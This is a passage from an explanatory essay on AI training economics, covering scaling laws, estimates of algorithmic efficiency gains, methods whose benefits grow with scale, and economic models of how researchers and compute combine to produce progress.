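| What the lab wants to maximise | Chance of success at which the two options are equal |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | 11% |
| The logarithm of effective compute | 30% |
| The fall in loss, from the worked example | 35% |

The last figure comes from the corrected Chinchilla fit, in which a doubling from 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.016, about 35 per cent of the 0.046 reduction from a tenfold gain. But even a small chance of a tenfold gain may be the better choice if only the best model on the market makes much money and a doubling would still leave the lab in third place.

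The comparison also assumes that the project costs as much as the doubling, that it either works completely or not at all, and that the tenfold gain holds at full scale. The assumption about cost matters most because labs can test many ideas on small models, as the spending figures in the previous section suggest. If the lab could test ten independent ideas of this kind for the price of one doubling, it would have an 89 per cent chance that at least one worked. Even if it could use only one success, the research would add almost three steps on average, compared with one for the larger run.

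A successful method also helps with every later model, a benefit the comparison doesn't include. So the risk argument favours scale over expensive research projects that are likely to fail, but not over cheap experiments.

### The bitter lesson

Many researchers also favour scale because of the history of their field. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually proved the most effective, by a large margin.

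In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Each time, Sutton wrote, building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers who did it, but later held back progress.

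Sutton's essay advises researchers to look for methods, such as search and learning, that keep improving as computation grows. People sometimes cite it as a reason to buy more chips instead of doing research, but somebody had to invent the versions of search and learning that worked. As a small example, some recipes in the reinforcement-learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues looked better with little compute but turned out worse with more, and the researchers used scaling curves to tell which ones would still do well with more.

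Sutton also relied on computation becoming steadily cheaper. A researcher who waited ten years could run the same general method on a far faster machine for the same money. Frontier labs are increasing their compute much faster than chips are improving, and they cover most of the difference by spending more. The history is therefore stronger evidence that scale works than that it is worth any price.

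### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same curves can be read as evidence of failure. The graphs in the Kaplan paper have logarithmic axes, which make a very slow improvement look like a steady fall in loss. On the compute graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally regard a problem as close to hopeless if the compute it required grew that fast.

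Similarly, Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people would be disappointed if 70 times the resources brought only a noticeable improvement. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this, because they reduce the compute needed for every point on the curve without making the curve steeper. That holds only for methods that save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

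These numbers depend partly on which loss is measured. Most of the loss in the worked example is E, which no model can remove, so no amount of compute can halve the total. Halving the part above E takes about 50 times the compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla fit, which is a large increase but far less than a million times. Returns diminish either way, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their own power laws imply this.

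What matters more is how much a small fall in loss is worth. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvement in the loss might hide large changes in what a model can do. Gopher and Chinchilla offer some evidence. If we put their sizes and training data into the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.026 lower, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. (The two models also differed in their optimizer and in how they split text into tokens, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.)

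Small improvements per token can compound over a long text. In the worked example, ten times the compute raises the geometric average probability of the correct next token from about 14.2 to 14.8 per cent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the true text a probability about a hundred times higher. Similarly, if a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes less than 1 per cent of such tasks, while a model that is right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent. A customer who has no use for the less accurate model might therefore pay well for the more accurate one.

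Ord accepts this reply and calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Labs could afford the poor returns because their early models were cheap enough that they could increase spending thousands of times over. They also hope for an enormous payoff, since a system that could do half of all human work would repay almost any training cost. If revenue rises fast enough as models improve, the financial return on compute could be good even while the technical return is poor. The scaling laws predict loss, not revenue, so they can't be used to tell whether revenue will rise that fast.

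Ord also infers from the poor returns that much better methods may exist. People become generally intelligent without reading anything close to the whole internet, so it must be possible to learn from far less data. If someone finds a design that scales better, the labs could immediately run it in the enormous data centres they built for today's methods.

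## How much efficiency research yields, and why the gains depend on scale

If much better training methods exist, as Ord suspects, the past rate of discovery gives some idea of how quickly labs might find them. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold a year. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, so better methods may have contributed about as much to capability gains as bigger training runs.

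Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and researchers disagree about what these estimates measure. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Another large part may come from a few old discoveries that become more valuable as training runs grow, in which case a lab would have to scale up to get those gains.

### Measuring the rate of progress

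Estimating software progress requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models. The simplest approach is to pick a level of capability and look for models that reached it with less and less compute. If one lab needed 10^24 FLOP and another matched it a year later with 10^23, the gain is tenfold a year. But few models at any given level have known training compute, and one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or more than 240 million-fold, in a year.

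Researchers can also fit one formula to many models, with capability depending on compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models going back to 2012, and their result became the usual baseline. They found that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. With later data, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

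The 2024 paper's formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could make the estimate much too high or much too low. Suppose that better methods add 10 points a year to the score a lab can reach on a fixed budget, and that ten times the compute also adds 10 points. The true rate of progress is then tenfold a year. If the richest labs also have the best data, ten times the compute might seem to add 20 points, and the estimate falls to 3.2-fold a year. If the small labs have the best methods instead, ten times the compute might seem to add only 5 points, and the estimate rises to a hundredfold. Anson Ho accepts the objection and says that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper found.

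A later study tried to get around this problem, and also around the short useful life of most tests, which are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and chose the values that best predicted the actual scores. Two models can then be compared even if nobody gave them the same test. The team related capability to compute like this:

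capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe, including the data. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a recipe, so differences between them should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a gain of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year.

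This estimate is very sensitive to k. With the Llama 1 value of 0.18, the gain is about fivefold a year, and with the Llama 2 value of 0.20, it is about fourfold. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies a gain of about twentyfold, and the team couldn't explain why it was so different. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain a year.

Anson Ho has collected these estimates along with two others from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Scher:

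| Estimate | Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | One formula for many models | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | One formula for many models | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | One formula, with k taken from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Falling compute at fixed levels of capability | 20× | 2× to 200× |

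Anson Ho's best guess, from February 2026, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate is higher than most others partly because it includes post-training, which they mostly omit for lack of public data. The first reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. But the first section's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies a gain of only twofold to fivefold a year.

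Efficiency gains are hard to plan around when annual progress could be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. Over five years, the low end would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 32, and the high end by a factor of more than 300 million.

People inside the labs have better data but may measure gains differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the efficiency gain was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests that this figure counts some gains twice. For example, if a lab buys more chips and connecting them all cuts utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent, the lab might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain when its engineers get utilisation back to 60 per cent, though they have only restored it to its normal level. The essay, whose author admits to having no experience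 of training language models, puts the total gain from core algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, excluding the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

### Why catching up looks so cheap

Scher's figure, the highest in the table, measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. Such catch-up estimates tend to be high, partly because they track the most efficient models of each period, which are often not the most capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the same effect in their own data, where the estimated gain rose from sixfold to ninefold a year when they tracked the models with the most efficient training recipes instead of the most capable models.

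A lab that is catching up can also train its model on the outputs of a leading one. As with DistilBERT, the apparent saving leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. The leading lab can't save compute this way because it has no better model to copy. Developers can also train for the tests that researchers use to judge whether they have caught up.

Copying probably doesn't explain all of the efficiency gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues still estimated a sixfold gain per year after excluding models they knew to be distilled.

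### Better data or better algorithms?

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At Anson Ho's figure of a tenfold efficiency gain per year, its training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. But both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain such a large gain.

Better data might explain some of the efficiency gains. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that the field has moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks developers want their models to do well. Labs pay heavily for such data, and Surge AI, a company that sells it, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, as large labs made bigger changes to their model designs and a new optimizer, Muon, began to replace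 the standard one.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text increased efficiency 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one increased it 3.7-fold.

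With both changes together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, much slower than any of the central estimates in the table. Over six years that comes to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. The experiment left out synthetic data and post-training, and the models may have been too small to benefit from some of the newer designs. Patel and Han think the main value of model research was to make large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small runs don't have those problems, so fixes for them show no gain there.

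Careful data selection may also matter less for full-size models. A small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found filtering helped at low compute but lost its advantage as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. So the 12-fold gain may not hold for a frontier model.

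### Taking a decade of gains apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Modern component | What it does | Efficiency gain |
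|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Sets how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes the output of each unit in the network | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05× |

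None of these comes close to explaining a factor of thousands, and their combined gain was even smaller than the table suggests. As the first section mentioned, all the changes since the older LSTM design gave a combined gain of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the measured gain was 1.33, while multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit it, so the test makes the modern engine look more important than it is.

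Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained. The team suspected that some discoveries helped far more in large training runs than in these tiny ones.

The obvious candidate was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers around 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. The team trained both designs at many sizes, subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss was proportional to compute^−0.067 for the LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for the Transformers.

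Because of that small difference in exponents, the gap widens as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. According to the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. By contrast, the changes to Transformers since 2017 hardly altered the exponent.

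The other candidate was the switch from Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. The Kaplan rule was nearly right for small models but became less accurate for larger ones. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the original Chinchilla fit puts the gain from switching at only 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 FLOP, about 7-fold at 10^23 and about 18-fold at 10^24. These estimates assume that developers had been following the Kaplan rule exactly, and for most models nobody knows whether they had.

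The team then extended all these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. Because the gains multiply, it is easiest to compare them by counting doublings:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with the Kaplan split | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else, mostly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
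| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, measured in doublings. The reconstructed total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data could explain some of the gap. But if the reconstruction is roughly right, most of the apparently steady progress came from two discoveries whose benefits grew each year as training runs got larger. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research brought perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

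### Extrapolating from very small models

The largest model in these scaling tests had 29 million parameters. By the standard formula, training it took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend to about 65,000 times as much compute. Nobody has trained a good LSTM with anywhere near 10^22 FLOP, and there isn't much reason to do so.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the difference between the two exponents. When they made it 25 per cent larger or smaller but kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent and let the rest of the curve move with it, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case. Their estimated 88 per cent share is therefore more reliable than the 3,360-fold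 total, though both figures come from the same small models.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. With better settings at each size, the LSTM curve might be steeper. The team found that a single-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at every size they tested, but a thorough search at larger sizes would be very expensive.

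Some independent evidence comes from larger runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer to compare its training compute with that of rival translation systems. The best rival had needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23-fold. A second comparison gave about 52-fold. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues gives 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 60-fold. These figures agree well enough to make a large advantage at around 10^19 FLOP believable, but they can't confirm that it kept growing over another thousandfold increase in compute.

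The reconstruction may understate how much the gain from mixture-of-experts designs depends on scale. It treats the gain as a constant twofold, but Forethought points to two later studies that found larger gains. One estimated 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grew with training compute.

### Methods that help only at scale

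Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments of their own. They added one method at a time to a small GPT-2-style model, in versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how many training steps it took to match the unmodified model. Two of the methods change attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares part of the stored information about them, which saves a great deal of memory at inference. A figure below one means that the method made training less efficient:

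| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

(FlashAttention organises the same calculation so that it runs faster on a chip.) The two attention methods did substantial harm in the smaller model but almost none in the larger one, so a researcher who tested only the smaller model would have rejected them.

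Sanderson and colleagues class the methods in the bottom half of the table as useful at every scale. The methods did help both models, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling, it would not be worth much to a frontier lab. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. In the larger model, the reported losses for the two attention methods are lower than the unmodified model's, which should mean gains above one, so those figures are only approximate.

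### When the cheaper method depends on the budget

Reinforcement learning gives a clearer example of how the ranking of two methods can change. The training program has to work out which of the model's attempts were better than expected. A method called PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. A newer method, GRPO, has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Most open developers switched to GRPO after DeepSeek used it for its R1 reasoning model, but several recent papers have reported better results with critics.

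Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They found that much depends on the batch size, the number of attempts that go into each adjustment of the model. A critic makes each adjustment less noisy, but its predictions are imperfect, so it can also push the model in a slightly wrong direction. A larger batch averages out the noise, but it can't remove the critic's error. The team approximates how closely an adjustment points in the right direction as:

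accuracy = c ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ batch size)

Here c is the accuracy the method would reach with an unlimited batch. Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has c = 0.80 and noise of 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and noise of 1,000. With 64 attempts per batch, PPO's accuracy is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.23. With 4,096 attempts, PPO reaches 0.79 and GRPO reaches 0.85. The two methods are equally accurate at about 2,100 attempts per batch.

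The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 1,024, and caught up with the versions that relied on it less. On long computer tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led at a batch size of 128, but GRPO had caught up by 2,048. Once the two performed equally well, GRPO needed less compute because it had no critic to train, so the critic was worth training only on a small budget.

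The length and difficulty of the task also mattered. In a simple simulation of a swinging pendulum, GRPO was ahead of the most critic-dependent PPO at a batch size of 4 when each attempt lasted 5 steps, but it needed a batch size of 65,536 to get ahead when each attempt lasted 200 steps. In a harder simulation of a running animal, also with 200 steps, two of the three versions of PPO were still ahead at 65,536. A lab with a large budget that trains models for very long tasks might therefore still want a critic. The language models were small, and Wei and colleagues trained only one model per setting on the computer tasks, so the exact batch sizes at which GRPO overtakes PPO probably won't carry over to a frontier lab.

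### What small trials miss

As discussed in the third section, a lab can test many ideas on small models with the compute that one larger run would use. But because efficiency gains depend on scale, the method that does best on small models may not be the best one for a large run.

In a made-up example, one method gives a 1.5-fold gain at every scale. A second does harm at 10^20 FLOP, where its gain is 0.7-fold, but that gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. The second method roughly breaks even at 10^21, slightly outperforms the first at 10^22, and reaches a 3.5-fold gain at 10^24. A lab that tests only at 10^20 will reject it, even though it is the better method at large scale. Testing at two or three sizes might reveal the trend early.

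Many ideas that look good at small scale stop looking good at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. The larger tests described in the second section are meant to catch these failures. At the central price given there, a trial with a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute would cost about $11 million, and ten would cost more than $100 million.

Large trials may even make good methods easier to find. A new idea has to beat a standard method that researchers have tuned for years, and a first attempt at the new idea is usually clumsy. If the idea's advantage grows with compute, a large enough trial will show it even when the attempt is clumsy. Forethought imagines a world that had missed the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, and that would still be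 too large a gain to overlook.

It is less clear how large the trials have to be. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a plain account of the Sanderson team's work, Josephson (2025) estimates that scale-dependent methods have produced perhaps 99 per cent of the gain from better algorithms, and concludes that labs with a lot of compute have a big advantage in finding them. Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though only a few runs worldwide are now at the frontier.

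Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is far more than most outside researchers have, and probably enough to spot a promising trend. On this view, a lab needs enough compute to test many ideas at middling sizes, but not a frontier-sized run for each one. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, since the Transformer showed a clear advantage at under 10^20 FLOP.

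### How growing compute inflates the gains

When a method improves with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that keeps training larger mixture-of-experts models without changing its methods. Its efficiency gain would seem to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at twofold, showing no progress, when measured against ordinary Transformers.

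Forethought used figures from an earlier version of that study to estimate how fast progress would have been with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the Transformer.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how a lab would measure its own progress. Davidson wants to know how fast methods could improve if AI systems did the research while compute stayed nearly constant, but the arithmetic applies to any lab. In a made-up example, a lab trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better methods. It can calculate the efficiency gain at the new level of compute or at the old one:

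| | At 2026 compute | At 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

Davidson guesses that labs use the first calculation. It gives a higher figure because the new methods work better with more compute. But the distortion is fairly small, since three quarters of the gain, measured in doublings, remains when compute is held constant. If a lab compares its methods every year or every few months, its compute doesn't grow much between comparisons. The distortion is far larger for a study that compares today's models with LSTMs, because compute has grown many thousandfold since leading language models last used LSTMs.

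The argument depends on invented numbers and a guess about what labs do. Davidson asks the labs to publish the real figures. A method whose gain rose more steeply with scale would also widen the gap between the two columns.

However, the higher figure is the useful one for a lab that intends to keep growing. With the new methods, the lab in the example would have 2.5 times its 2025 effective compute if it kept its compute the same, and ten times if it tripled its compute. Tripling compute therefore quadruples the total, because the lab's research has made each additional FLOP contribute more effective compute.

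## How researchers, AI tools and computing power combine to produce progress

Researchers find efficiency gains by thinking of ideas and testing them on chips. To find more, a lab can hire researchers, buy more compute for experiments, or use AI agents to do research. If researchers or agents could find more gains without many more chips, a lab could spend less on scaling up models and training data and still progress as fast.

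Economists treat research as a kind of production, with effort going in and discoveries coming out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the process at an AI lab like this:

new efficiency per year = θ × A^φ × (research input)^λ

A is the efficiency the lab has reached, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. Research input is a single measure of people and experiment compute. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.7, for example, twice the input produces only about 1.6 times as much new efficiency per year. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the one before.

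### Why steady progress takes more and more research

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from computer chips. For decades, manufacturers doubled the density of their chips about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), but progress stayed steady because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of industries, products and firms.

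Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were at the start. The next doubling would bring that to 64 million, and it seems odd to expect it to take no more work than the first.

AI labs need to think in doublings, because doubling efficiency is worth as much to them as doubling the chip budget, however many doublings came before. If each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, buying chips becomes relatively more attractive, unless chips also become harder to get.

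### What happens when a lab doubles its researchers

The returns parameter r measures how well research keeps up with its growing difficulty:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln(3), or 1.10. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals λ ÷ (1 − φ) in Whitfill and Wu's equation. Chip density doubled every two years, a growth rate of 0.35, while research effort grew at about 0.068. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip density.

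For an example with r = 1, suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0. A lab starts with an efficiency of 1, and every 100 researchers add 1 to it each year. The lab's experiment compute grows in proportion to its staff.

| End of year | 100 researchers throughout | 200 researchers throughout | 100 researchers, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

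The lab with 200 researchers pulls ahead quickly in the first year, but its efficiency never reaches twice that of the lab with 100. Its growth also slows, from threefold in the first year to less than 1.3-fold in the fourth. Efficiency keeps doubling only at the lab that keeps doubling its staff. With r = 2, permanently doubling research input would eventually make efficiency four times what it would otherwise have been, but growth would still slow if the input then stayed constant.

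### Estimating r for AI

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that r for AI is about 1. They use one of the lower estimates of efficiency growth from the previous section, a tripling every year, and estimate that research input also triples every year.

An estimate of research input has to combine people and chips. A lab that spends its money well will shift it between the two until the last dollar on either buys the same amount of progress. In that case, each input's growth can be weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. In an older estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff doubled and compute grew 3.3-fold, research input would grow by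 a factor of 2^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3), or about 2.8, close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of threefold.

The estimate of r is as uncertain as the rate of software progress it depends on. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is 2.1. If it improves only 1.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues give for small training runs, r is about 0.4. The calculation also leaves out what labs pay for training data. If better data produced much of the efficiency gain, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, then some of the progress credited to researchers and chips came from data that labs bought.

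If r is near 1, AI labs have had much lower returns than the chip industry and have made up for it by expanding their research much faster. With r = 1, a lab whose staff and experiment compute grew by only 20 per cent a year would eventually improve its efficiency at the same rate. A lab can't count on threefold yearly efficiency gains as a substitute for buying chips, because those gains came while its experiment compute was also growing about threefold a year.

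### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

So far, people and compute have grown together. If only one of them grows, the effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and a lab responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

When the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a lab short of chips can still make good progress by hiring. Researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn from small runs what they would otherwise have tested in large ones. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements. Researchers produce ideas faster than the lab can test them, and each additional researcher contributes less. At zero, a lab needs researchers and compute in a fixed ratio, and adding researchers without adding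 chips achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula:

research input = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research input grows if a lab adds labour but not compute. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is two thirds.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
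|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.20× | 1.49× |
| 1 | 1.26× | 4.6× |
| 2.58 | 1.30× | 20× |

The value of σ matters little to a lab thinking of doubling its staff, unless σ is very low, but it matters enormously to a lab that could have a hundred times as much labour. No lab could hire that many people, but AI agents might one day supply that much labour.

### Two opposite answers from the same labs

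To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the amount of research compute and its price. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees should be good substitutes.

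That is what the raw figures suggest, with σ at 2.58. But a FLOP may be the wrong unit. As frontier models grow, an experiment has to grow too if it is to show whether an idea will work in the next big model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its best model:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

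Here x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that people and experiments have to grow together.

The two versions disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If chips become ten times cheaper per FLOP but the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were buying much more of it, as one would expect if it can substitute for researchers. If experiments were getting more expensive faster than wages were rising, labs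 were spending more on them because extra staff couldn't replace them.

The data don't show which version is right. No company publishes its research compute for every year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter much if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is most troubling for the second version, because a fixed fraction means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, and the data therefore can't show what happens when a lab can run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

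The first version also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are substitutes, to 0.89, which implies that they are complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49. The full data set has only 27 observations, and its staff numbers include salespeople and managers as well as researchers.

The truth is probably between these results, since the evidence in section four suggests that labs need some large tests but not a frontier-sized run for every idea. Better judgement about which small results will hold up would raise x, so a lab could learn more from the chips it has.

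Labs could learn more about how staff and compute combine to produce progress by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why hiring is slower than buying chips

Compute at the big labs has grown faster than staff, at 3.3-fold a year compared with two- to threefold. Over three years, that comes to about 36-fold for compute and between 8- and 27-fold for staff. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly than total staff, since the labs have also been hiring people to sell and support their products.

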